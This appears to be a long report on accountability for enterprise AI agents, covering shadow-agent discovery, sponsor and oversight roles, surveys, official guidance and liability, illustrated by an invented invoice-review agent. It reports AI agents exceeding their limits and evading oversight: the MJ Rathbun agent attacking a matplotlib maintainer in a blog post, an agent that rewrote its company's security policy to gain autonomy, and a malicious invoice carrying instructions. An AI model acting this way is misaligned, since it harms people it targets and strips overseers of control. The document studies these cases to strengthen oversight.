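One way to find shadow agents is to look for access grants. When the clerk clicked "Allow" to let the tool read the mailbox, the mail system issued a grant through OAuth, a standard that lets one application use another on a person's behalf without their password. Okta's *Manage AI agents* describes a plugin that detects new grants in company-managed browsers. Another Okta product analyses them, and administrators can then revoke a grant or register the agent behind it.

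A search for new grants would miss one from January if the company installed the plugin in June. It would also miss the agent's access to the supplier database, because the agent logs in with a password, which creates no grant. The company therefore exports its mail system's list of existing grants and searches the database logs for accounts that are active at regular intervals through the night.

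Logs can also miss agents. The Executive Brief's *42% of leaders hide AI use* quotes Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that an agent running someone's browser "looks indistinguishable" from that person using it. Asking staff may be the only practical way to find such an agent, and they are more likely to answer if the company promises not to punish anyone who does.

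The next step is triage. Microsoft's *Triage Discovered Agents and Establish Ownership* asks security teams to classify each agent as approved, pending review or blocked, based on its business justification and security posture. The teams move unauthorised agents to a quarantined collection, then assign sponsors and technical owners. Microsoft's quarantine stops an agent from discovering other agents or being discovered by them. The quarantine in Kushwaha's draft blocks all access, but an agent in Microsoft's quarantine may still have access to data.

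The company classifies the invoice-review agent as pending. It finds no sign of an attack, and clerks are using the agent's proposals that morning. The repair takes two weeks:

1. On 10 September, the engineer copies the agent's instructions, settings and available logs before changing anything.
2. The engineer stops the agent's access to everything except the mailbox and supplier records. Clerks check every bank detail by hand.
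3. The security analyst asks who receives the proposals, which leads to the head of accounts payable.
4. The engineer creates an agent identity with permission to read invoices and supplier records and create proposals, moves the agent to it, and changes the "finance-reports" password.
5. The head of accounts payable and the engineer accept their roles on 24 September, and the agent enters the registry after a security review.

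When the engineer changes the password, they also have to update both reporting scripts. If they left the password unchanged, the online tool would still have a working password for the supplier database.

### What a late assignment cannot restore

In March, somebody used the "finance-reports" account to change a supplier's bank details. The database log records the account and the time, but the agent, the clerk and both scripts all had the password, so the log doesn't show who made the change. The engineer can compare the time with the tool's run history, if the tool still has it, and may conclude that it was probably the agent. The new identity makes attribution possible only from September onwards.

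Many organisations would have this problem. In Baron's survey, where respondents could choose several answers, 43% said their agents used shared or generic service accounts and 31% said agents worked under a person's identity. Only 36% gave an agent a dedicated identity. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a February survey by Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, in which 26% of 300 business leaders were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident.

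Nobody recorded the agent's purpose in January either, so there is nothing to compare its behaviour with. If the engineer writes a purpose in September by listing what the agent does, everything it does will fit. Suppose it has been reading supplier contracts since April. The list would include this whether the clerk added the task deliberately or the agent found the folder by itself. It would be better for the head of accounts payable to write down what finance needs before seeing the logs. The engineer could then look for activity outside that description, although it would reflect only what finance needs now.

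Excess permissions are also hard to remove after deployment. Of the organisations in Baron's survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need, though 53% agreed only "somewhat". Usage records help to identify the excess, but an agent may use a permission only because it has it. It may also need a permission it has not used for months, for example to close the accounts at year-end. The company could not safely reduce the access of "finance-reports" because the scripts depended on it. Starting with an identity that has no permissions and adding access for each stated need is slower, but it gives a baseline that somebody has chosen.

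By September, removing the agent has become difficult because the clerks have stopped checking bank details themselves. Another team may also have connected its own software to the agent's output. Microsoft warns that blocking unapproved agents can disrupt workflows until somebody establishes ownership. An approver who would have rejected the agent in January may therefore accept it now, even though its weaknesses are the same. The company can make a later refusal more realistic by approving the agent for 60 days and having clerks work without it one day a week.

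A willing sponsor may be the hardest thing to find. The head of accounts payable is being asked to answer for an agent they did not choose, which has been running for eight months and has an unexplained change of bank details in its history. They may reasonably refuse, or accept only because somebody has to. If they accept, the company should start their sponsorship on 24 September and record that nobody was accountable before then. Backdating the role would make the registry look complete, but it would blame the sponsor for decisions they never had a chance to make.

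### An agent whose operator nobody could find

In February 2026, a GitHub account for an agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the proposal answered a request for a minor speed improvement, which the project had labelled a good first task. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him.

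Shambaugh described what followed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog. Nobody claimed the agent, and it kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh publicly asked its operator to come forward, and asked anyone who replied to prove they controlled the agent by posting a unique key from one of its accounts. Public GitHub records showed that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the attack about eight hours into that period. The records were good evidence that the agent was working by itself, but they did not identify the operator.

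The operator later came forward anonymously, and The Shamblog published their explanation. The operator called the agent a social experiment, said they had supervised it with replies of five to ten words, and denied ordering or reviewing the attack. They had given it separate accounts on an isolated machine, which protected their personal data but left outsiders with no link from the agent to its operator. They had also switched between several companies' models, so no single provider could see everything the agent did. The agent ran for six more days after publishing the post.

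Much remained unclear after the operator came forward. The agent could edit the file that defined its personality, and the operator did not know when two combative lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added or changed. Shambaugh, who had no activity logs from outside GitHub, estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists an "unknown deployer".

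Somebody was running this agent all along and could have stopped it, but the person it harmed had no way to reach them. A company's internal registry would not have solved that, since the operator was apparently a private individual and outsiders cannot read such registries anyway. The case is better evidence for putting a working contact on an agent's public accounts. The invented company could easily do this by adding the accounts-payable team's address to every email its agent sends to a supplier.

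### What surveys say about ownership

The most quoted figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a survey commissioned by the identity-software company Strata. It found that 21% of organisations keep a real-time registry of their agents. Another 32% keep records but don't update them in real time, 32% plan to build a registry within a year, and 8% have none.

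Strata says that 28% can reliably trace agents' actions to "a human sponsor" in all environments, but the wording in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is "to a human or system". An organisation that traces a payment proposal to a scheduling program would count under this wording, even if nobody knows who set up the program. The share that can always trace actions to a person is therefore probably below 28%. A further 46% can trace actions in some environments, 9% cannot trace them at all and 16% are unsure.

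In Baron's survey, 25% strongly agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator, which is close to the 28% who chose "reliably" and "all environments" in the Strata survey. Another 44% agreed somewhat, so Baron's combined figure of 69% looks far more reassuring. According to Baron's report, 68% could not *very* clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. The press release, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), leaves out "very".

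An agent can also have a named owner on record without it being clear who is in charge. The Executive Brief reports a survey by the IT software company Ivanti in which 85% of IT professionals said every agent had a named owner, but only 42% said ownership was clear. At least 43% therefore said every agent had a named owner but did not say ownership was clear. Listing an agent's builder as its owner by default could produce this result.

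Other surveys cover related questions. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) asked employees about unapproved AI tools, including chatbots and writing assistants as well as agents. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports a Harris Poll for Dataiku, an AI software company, on agents that broke company policy. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) asked security chiefs to rate their own ability to find agents.

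| Who paid | Respondents | Date | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 285 IT and security professionals | September–October 2025 | They can reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system in all environments | 28% |
| Strata | The same 285 | September–October 2025 | They keep a real-time registry of agents | 21% |
| Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | They agree that they can trace an agent's actions to the context or initiator | 69% |
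| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | They discovered previously unknown agents in the past year | 82% |
| Okta | 492 knowledge workers | March 2026 | They have used an AI tool for work without explicit approval | 52% |
| Okta | 306 security chiefs and executives | June 2026 | They are confident they can identify all their agents | 47% |
| Ivanti | IT professionals, within a survey of 3,900 employees | Published 2026 | Every agent has a named owner | 85% |
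| Dataiku | 685 chief information officers | Published September 2026 | They saw an agent break policy in a way that affected the business or customers | 31% |

All of these companies sell software for AI, IT or security. Strata, Aembit and Token Security each paid for a Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write its questions, although the alliance analysed the answers. The funders had a reason to ask about problems their products address, though this does not make the results false. The respondents also described their own organisations, and an IT manager who says every agent has an owner may never have looked for agents outside the registry.

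The Token survey shows that confident answers can be unreliable. Of its respondents, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown ones within the past year, so at least half gave both answers. The two answers do not always conflict, because some respondents may have become confident after finding the missing agents. The survey's headline that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents overstates the result, since respondents reported only past discoveries. The number of agents a company discovers also depends on how well it searches.

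### Do owned agents cause fewer incidents?

These surveys also report incidents, but the totals depend heavily on the question asked. In the Token survey, 65% reported at least one incident related to agents in the past year. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, which the security company Zenity commissioned, 47% reported a security incident involving an agent. Neither figure separates agents that had an accountable person from those that did not.

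Okta's survey of security chiefs comes closer because it compares companies by how mature they consider their governance of agents, but it still provides little evidence about the effect of naming an owner. Half of the "advanced" companies can revoke an agent's access within minutes, against 26% overall. Among the "reactive" companies, 18% cannot identify or stop a rogue agent at all, against 5% overall. Okta defined "advanced" companies as those with automated, real-time access controls and continuous monitoring, so they can revoke access quickly almost by definition.

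According to VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, 69% of companies let at least some agents share credentials, and these companies have incidents more often. Sharing credentials makes attribution harder. However, companies that allow it may also have more agents or weaker security in general, which could explain the higher incident rate.

Incident counts are hard to interpret, as the British results show. In Okta's survey, Britain had the highest share of companies rating themselves advanced, at 36%. In the Dataiku survey, it also had a higher rate of harmful policy breaches than the average, 53% against 31%. Better monitoring could explain the higher breach rate, since companies that watch their agents see more of what goes wrong. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because only 49% of British respondents could supply an audit trail of what an agent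 had done.

A useful study would follow individual agents. Researchers could record when each agent began work, when a sponsor and an oversight owner accepted it, what it could access and when incidents occurred. They could then compare incidents per month between owned and unowned agents with similar access. If they didn't account for access, owned agents might look more dangerous, because companies tend to assign owners first to the agents that can do the most damage. Incidents among unowned agents might also go unnoticed.

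Having an owner does not guarantee that an agent will behave well. The Executive Brief cites an anecdote from George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, about an agent that everyone knew belonged to the head of a very large American company. The agent rewrote the company's security policy to give itself more autonomy and passed every credential check. The company noticed only by accident.

### Why a coverage figure can mislead

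Companies often report coverage, the share of agents with an active sponsor. Suppose the invented company has grown to 400 registered agents, of which 380 have an active sponsor. Its coverage is 380 ÷ 400, or 95%. A search then finds 200 more agents without a sponsor, and coverage drops to 380 ÷ 600, about 63%. The company is no worse off, because those agents already existed and it can now deal with them.

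A manager with a 95% coverage target therefore has a reason not to search. Some organisations could not calculate the lower figure. *The State of AI 2026* (Osterman Research, 2026), commissioned by AvePoint, found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity.

The company can estimate how many agents its search missed if it searches in two ways. Say the access grants reveal 150 unregistered agents and the logs reveal 100, with 50 on both lists. That makes 200 different agents. The logs caught 50 of the 150 agents from the grants, or one in three. If they also caught one in three of all unregistered agents, the total is 300:

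150 × 100 ÷ 50 = 300

About 100 agents would still be undiscovered, and coverage would be 380 ÷ 700, or 54%. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make an agent more likely to be on the second. But an agent on company systems may appear on both lists, while one on an employee's own laptop may appear on neither, so 300 is probably too low.

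Coverage also counts sponsors who have not accepted the role. If a default or an assignment rule supplied 100 of the 380 sponsors and they never replied, only 280 of the 600 known agents, or 47%, have a sponsor who has accepted. A clean-up could raise this to 100% in a month, but the new figure would not show that hundreds of agents had worked for a year with nobody accountable. The company therefore also reports the number of days between each agent's first action on real systems and its sponsor's acceptance, which is zero or negative for an agent that went through onboarding and more than 240 for the clerk's agent.

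The company lists agents with powerful permissions separately because an average would hide the cases that matter most. Twenty unowned agents that can release money are a bigger problem than two hundred that summarise public web pages. The company also gives the date of its latest search.

### The case for assigning people later

The company's onboarding took more than a week, not counting the time spent preparing the request. That is reasonable for an agent that influences payments, but it is a lot to ask of a clerk who wants to test whether a model can read twenty old invoices and may abandon the idea by the afternoon. Naming the responsible people later saves work on agents that never become important.

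Strict rules can also lead employees to hide what they are doing. In Okta's survey of workers, 57% gave a slow or difficult approval process as a reason for using unapproved tools. Okta's report on security chiefs warns that blocking such tools makes employees hide their use even more. Blocking was still the most common response when security teams found unapproved AI, at 35%, compared with 29% for bringing the tool under governance.

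Figures from Okta, which sells software for governing agents, suggest that faster approval would solve only part of the problem. More workers said that using their own accounts was easier (80%) or that their team already used the tool and considered it normal (78%). Only 6% did not know they needed approval. The share who had used unapproved tools varied from 31% in France to 67% in the United States, which suggests that habits and workplace rules matter as well as the speed of approval.

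These objections are convincing against full onboarding for every experiment. They are much weaker against recording a name, a purpose and an end date, which takes about two minutes. The company can start there and add duties as the agent gains access:

| What the agent can reach | What the company requires first |
|---|---|
| Test data only | The builder's name, one sentence of purpose and an end date within 30 days |
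| Real company data, read-only | A separate agent identity, a sponsor who accepts, and a check of what the agent reads |
| Systems where it can change records or influence payments | A separate sponsor and oversight owner, a security review and a test of the power to stop it |

In the Token survey, 53% of organisations already divided agents' work in a similar way, letting agents act alone on low-risk tasks and requiring a person to review riskier ones.

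The scheme works only if an agent cannot gain access without triggering the next row. So the company asks for the registry entry before it issues any credential, and it stops employees from approving new mailbox grants for outside tools on their own. It promises to answer requests for read-only access within one working day, because people would go back to using borrowed passwords if they had to wait too long. It also checks for access that agents gain indirectly through groups.

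Some employees will still share a password, so the company has to keep searching. But the clerk in accounts payable would have had an easier legitimate option. In January, they would have filled in a two-minute form and tried the agent on old invoices. In February, when the agent needed access to the live mailbox, the head of accounts payable would have had to decide whether finance wanted it, while refusing still had no downside.

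## What official guidance and law ask of named people

The invented company wrote its own ownership rules because no authority had written any. Security agencies in several countries now advise organisations to decide who is accountable for an AI agent, and Singapore has published a framework that covers the question. Both the advice and the framework are voluntary. A binding European Union rule will require organisations to assign people to oversee AI systems for certain uses from December 2027. None of these documents requires both a sponsor and an oversight owner.

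### The joint guidance of six agencies

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) first published its joint guidance with five other agencies on 1 May 2026. The others are the American agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The identity advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is mostly about the agent. They say developers should give every agent its own identity with unique cryptographic keys or certificates, and a registry should tie each identity to the roles the agent may perform. They do not mention a responsible person among the registry's contents, so a company could follow this advice fully with a registry that contains no human names.

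The agencies say much less about people. They tell organisations to "define legal accountability and risk ownership" in their policies, and to assign responsibility clearly for errors and harmful outcomes. Neither recommendation specifies who should be responsible, so a department or committee would satisfy both. The agencies also recommend separating duties, but between agents rather than people. For example, one agent might coordinate a task, another only read data, and a third carry out actions.

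The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which does affect the invoice-review agent's sponsor. The agent reads bank details and influences payments, so it arguably falls outside that limit. Having a clerk approve every payment reduces the possible harm but doesn't make the bank details less sensitive. If the company goes ahead anyway, the head of accounts payable should put "risk ownership" into practice by recording why finance accepts the risk.

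### The British centre's five questions

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre turned the joint guidance into more direct advice two weeks later, in NCSC's *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026). According to the text carried by the business site New Business, people remain accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, its access, its safeguards and the consequences of its operation. Before anyone connects the agent to real systems or data, the organisation should know:

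- who owns it
- who approves its access
- who monitors its behaviour
- who reviews incidents
- who can stop it.

The invented company can answer all five questions. The manager of the supplier database approves access, the engineer monitors the agent with help from the security analyst, the head of security reviews incidents, and either accountable person can stop the agent. Only the question about ownership needs two names, the sponsor's and the oversight owner's. Another company could follow the advice by naming the same person in all five answers.

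The centre also wants the responsible people to be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". The company's written promise not to blame a sponsor for a false alarm partly meets this aim.

In August, the NCSC published interim advice for organisations that run highly autonomous agents, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. For higher-risk uses, it recommends real-time monitoring and "named individuals or groups" responsible for agents' activity, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Of the security agencies' advice, this comes closest to recommending a named person, although a named group is enough.

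Other parts of the August advice would change what the invented company does. The centre suggests that organisations may want to run early experiments in office hours and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The company's invoice-review agent queried payroll at 02:10, and nobody read the alert until 07:00. The centre also warns that stopping an agent may take more than ending its process, and recommends that organisations be able to cut its network access and its connection to the model. The company's test covers only disabling the agent's identity, so the engineer should add both of these to it.

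The centre encourages organisations to make an agent's activity easy for outsiders to trace, for example by putting identifying information in its outgoing messages. An operator who wants to stay hidden, as MJ Rathbun's did, can ignore this advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice, so the wording on named people could change.

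### NIST's link between an action and a person

The US standards agency has focused on the narrower problem of proving who authorised an agent's action. In the agency's February concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose a project that would link each logged action to the agent that took it, and link agents to the identities of specific users. An investigator could then trace a payment proposal to the agent and then to the person who had delegated the task.

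The paper contains more questions than answers. Booth and colleagues ask how to bind an agent's identity to a human's when a person has to approve an action, and how to achieve non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that nobody can later credibly deny having authorised the action. They are considering existing standards, including OAuth and SCIM. They limit the first phase to agents inside an organisation, where the organisation has more control. Agents from untrusted outside sources would come later.

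This link may lead to someone who is neither the sponsor nor the oversight owner. If a clerk asks the invoice-review agent to check the morning's invoices, the trail should end with the clerk. The clerk can explain why they started the task but not why the agent has access to supplier records. An investigator still needs the agent registry to find that out.

In August, NIST wrote that an agent's identity and permissions should be bound to the "user or system" operating it. For a nightly run, the operator could be a scheduling program rather than a clerk. Tracing the operator would then lead only to software, unless the registry linked the program or the agent to a person.

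NIST also warned against trying to solve the problem by asking people for approval more often. Users who get too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. Each click still creates a record with a name and a time, but the record no longer shows that anyone made a decision. As a possible remedy, NIST mentioned that model providers are developing approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions, which could reduce interruptions.

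The project has moved slowly since February. Comments on the concept paper closed on 2 April. NIST drew on them in an August post and promised another on the principles behind a durable design. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October. NIST's cyber security centre, the NCCoE, has also released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which has replaced "AI" in the project's name.) The centre now accepts feedback continuously. It aims eventually to produce a practice guide with working examples built in NIST's laboratories, but it still lists even a draft project description as a future step.

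### Singapore's division of responsibility

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. One of the framework's four parts is about making people "meaningfully accountable", and it divides the work inside an organisation among four groups:

| Group | Main responsibilities | At the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Key decision makers | Set the goals, the permitted uses and the overall approach to risk | Senior managers, with the head of accounts payable for this agent |
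| Product teams | Design, test, deploy and monitor the agent | The platform engineer |
| Cyber security team | Sets security rules and tests the defences | The head of security and the analyst |
| Users | Follow the rules and use the agent's output responsibly | The clerks |

This is the closest official match to the two roles, because it separates the people who decide what agents are for from the people who build and monitor them. But the authority assigns the work to teams across the whole organisation rather than to two people for each agent. A company could therefore have all four groups and still not know who wants the invoice-review agent to continue.

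The authority also recommends using contracts to settle who does what between the organisation and the companies that supply the model, the agent and its tools. This would help with the Copilot Studio agents described earlier, whose credentials only Microsoft can manage.

The framework suggests tying an agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. As with the proposed SCIM format, a company that chooses a supervising agent should make sure the chain of supervision ends with a person.

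### The EU's duty to assign oversight

The EU's AI Act is the only binding law among these documents. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system in its work (a "deployer") must assign human oversight to individual people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need.

These conditions would rule out some of the bad assignments described earlier. A clerk who became sponsor by default may lack the authority, and a finance director who inherited twelve agents may lack the training. An engineer may have both but lack support, because they have no time for the role.

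Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the overseers can understand its limits, watch for problems, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The overseers should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

The Act's "human oversight" differs from the oversight owner's job. The overseer of an invoice-review agent could be a clerk who checks each proposal and can reject it but has no control over the agent's credentials. Article 26 also doesn't require anyone to decide whether the agent should still exist. A company that falls under the Act should therefore record its overseers separately from the oversight owner, even if one person is both.

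The Act has no separate category for agents, so the duty depends on what an agent is for. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, grading students and controlling critical infrastructure. Some AI systems that are safety components of products such as machinery or medical devices are also high-risk. Some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work are exempt, unless they profile people.

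Checking suppliers' invoices is not on the list, so the duty probably doesn't cover the invoice-review agent. The duty could apply later, even if the agent's permissions stayed the same. For example, if the company had the agent use its records to rate each clerk's performance, the agent would be evaluating workers, which the Act treats as high-risk. The sponsor is the person most likely to notice such a change of purpose.

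An EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

In the table comparing the documents, "defined responsibility" means that an organisation has to decide who does the work but can assign it to a team or a job title.

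| Document | Binding? | Named individual or defined responsibility? | Separates sponsor and oversight owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, Australian Signals Directorate and partners | No | Defined responsibility | No |
| UK centre's May advice, NCSC | No | Defined responsibility, with five questions to answer | No, although the questions allow it |
| UK centre's August advice, as Turner reports it | No | Named individuals or groups, for higher-risk uses | No |
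| Concept paper, Booth and colleagues | No, a draft for comment | The individual user who delegated the task | No |
| Singapore's framework | No | Defined responsibility for four groups | Partly, between teams |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Individuals, though the Act sets no single owner for each system | No |

A company that wants one rule for all its agents could start with the British centre's five questions and add the EU's conditions for the people it chooses. The questions are short enough for a registration form, and the conditions would improve an assignment even where the law doesn't require them. The company would still have to split the ownership question.

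### Why naming an employee does not move liability

Being accountable for an agent inside the company does not mean having to pay for the harm it does. Suppose the invoice-review agent misreads an invoice, the clerk approves the proposal, and a supplier receives half of what it is owed. The supplier's contract is with the company, and an internal record naming the head of accounts payable as the agent's sponsor does not change that contract.

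The same is generally true when there is no contract. In many legal systems, an employer is liable for harm that its employees cause in the course of their work. Assigning an employee to look after an agent makes supervision part of their work, so tends to confirm the company's liability. Regulators also usually start with the organisation. *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, gives the example of a customer who cannot contest an agent's refusal of a refund because nobody can explain it. The forum warns that the organisation deploying such an agent risks breaching consumer, contract and data protection law. Under the EU's AI Act, the deployer must assign overseers, so a company that chooses an untrained person is itself in breach.

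In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible after a passenger relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from its website chatbot. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The case was a small claim about a chatbot and does not bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply at least as strongly to an agent that a company has connected to its own payment system.

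An employee can still be personally liable, for example if they use the agent to commit fraud. A law can also place duties on a named person. In Britain, banks and many other financial firms must give regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The manager may then have to pay as well as the firm, which remains liable for its own breach. This liability depends on a statute, a regulator and a formal appointment, and an entry in a company's agent registry provides none of these.

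Before people accept a role, the company should tell them in writing that it will not treat their registry entry as a promise to pay for the agent's mistakes. Otherwise a cautious employee might refuse the role or, worse, accept it and hide problems. The company can still discipline somebody who ignores an alert, under the employment rules that cover any other neglected duty.

### Proposals to register agents to a legal person

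Liability is of little use to someone who can't find out whose agent harmed them, as Scott Shambaugh discovered. Some researchers have therefore proposed giving agents identifiers that can be traced to a legal person, which can be a human or an organisation such as a company.

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI suggest giving each running agent a unique identifier, comparable to a business registration, with information about the user it works for. They would keep identification optional in many settings to protect anonymity, but a bank or another outside party could demand it before a high-stakes transaction, to be sure that a person can be held to account if something goes wrong. Chan, Wei and colleagues develop a similar idea in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) and call the link between an agent and a legal identity "identity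 binding". Both are research proposals and create no duty to register.

Under such a scheme, the invoice-review agent might have to present its identifier when it emails a supplier. The supplier could then check that the agent belongs to the invented company before replying with new bank details, which would make it harder for a criminal to pose as the company's agent.

The scheme would work only if others refused to deal with unregistered agents. MJ Rathbun's operator had no reason to volunteer their identity, so GitHub or the matplotlib project would have had to ask for it. Requiring identification would also shut out people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and operators could evade the rule by stealing or buying someone else's identifier. Shavit and colleagues compare the problem to identity checks in finance, where criminals already have strong incentives to cheat.

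A genuine registration may not lead to anyone who can help either. An operator could register an agent to a company that has no money and no staff who know what the agent does. If the company is large, the supplier who calls its switchboard at seven in the morning still has to find someone who can stop the agent. A public register would work better if it also required a monitored contact address for each entry. The company could forward messages from that address to the current sponsor and oversight owner without publishing their names.

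## Whether a named person can answer for an autonomous agent

The strongest objection to naming sponsors and oversight owners is that it can give a company someone to blame without giving that person the knowledge or control to prevent harm. A company could keep perfect records of these people and still have nobody in control. Suppose the invoice-review agent proposes a payment to a criminal at three in the morning, and a clerk approves it at nine. The head of accounts payable, who is named in the registry, was asleep when the agent proposed the payment, did not build the model and could not have predicted what it would do with that invoice.

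### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, but that this protects the technology rather than the person. Designers, managers and regulators may have had as much control as the operator, or more, but attract less attention.

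Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the faulty pipe where the accident began and had kept the reactor running.

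The second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring automated systems. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice over and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft.

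Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses. Months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became public. Elish infers that crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. A company can therefore protect its staff by finishing the investigation before anyone announces who was at fault.

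Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. A few well-known accidents can show that moral crumple zones exist but not how common they are. Elish also accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since machines cannot be. The difficulty is choosing people whose control matches the blame they might face.

At the invented company, the nearest human operator is the clerk, who sees only what the agent displays and has dozens of proposals to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a person reviews three hundred proposals a day from an agent that can freeze borrowers' accounts. That leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. The organisation still answers for wrongly frozen accounts, and the reviewer's approvals are evidence that its oversight was badly designed. The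 problem should be fixed earlier, at the point where the agent forms its reasons for the freeze.

A sponsor is usually better placed than the clerk to answer for an agent, because the sponsor makes decisions before it acts and can switch it off. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) says that an accountable person needs both room to make their own decisions and a reason to fear punishment, and that people in crumple zones have only the second. The head of accounts payable meets both conditions, but a clerk who became a sponsor by default probably doesn't.

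Authority without knowledge isn't enough either. *Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on drone oversight, holds that overseers are morally responsible for a crash only if they contributed to it and understand why it happened and how to prevent it. The finance director who inherited twelve agents might not have that understanding.

The platform engineer understands the invoice-review agent and controls its permissions but not its model. If the vendor releases an update that doubles the number of wrong proposals, the engineer can notice the change and disable the agent but cannot repair the model. It would be fair to judge the engineer on how quickly they noticed, but not on the vendor's mistake.

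The best answer to Elish's argument is for the company to give the named person real authority to stop the agent and to promise not to punish false alarms. The evidence that this authority helps is indirect. The operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but lacked the information and authority to correct it, which suggests that an accountable person needs both. Elish does not compare people who had this authority with people who lacked it.

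### Answering for limits set in advance

Even a sponsor with full authority cannot approve every step of an agent that works all night. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes moving much of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. She would lose the benefit of having the agent if she approved every reply, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she could discover a harmful one too late.

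Instead, she first writes down the agent's rules and limits, the values it should respect, and the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. The agent works within them. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, then revises the rules. She can still intervene while it works, but mainly does so when one of her conditions is met.

Baum and colleagues argue that someone in this position must answer for what the agent does even if they were not at fault, because they could have taken precautions earlier. They call this "strict moral answerability". In the payroll incident, the head of accounts payable could not have foreseen that particular malicious invoice. But before the launch they could have asked what the agent would do if an invoice contained instructions, and they can reasonably be expected to explain why they didn't.

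Answerability without fault works only if the sponsor had a real opportunity to prevent what the agent did. A sponsor who accepts an agent in September could not have prevented what it did in March. The company must also keep explanation separate from punishment. If it treated every explanation as a confession, the sponsor would become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they did not control.

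Baum and colleagues divide failures into four kinds, for which different people may be responsible. The examples and the last column below apply their division to the invented company.

| Failure | Example | Who has to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Nobody said that the agent must not read contracts | The sponsor |
| Translation | The sponsor ruled out contracts, but the permission includes them | The oversight owner |
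| Compliance | The agent finds a way around a correct rule | The oversight owner, with the vendor |
| Inspection | The logs showed the problem, but nobody read them | Whoever had agreed to read them |

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) places all the responsibility on the people who configure an agent's operating limits. This prevents a company from blaming the software. Applied literally, though, it would make the engineer who set the limits answer for everything, including a purpose that the finance department chose.

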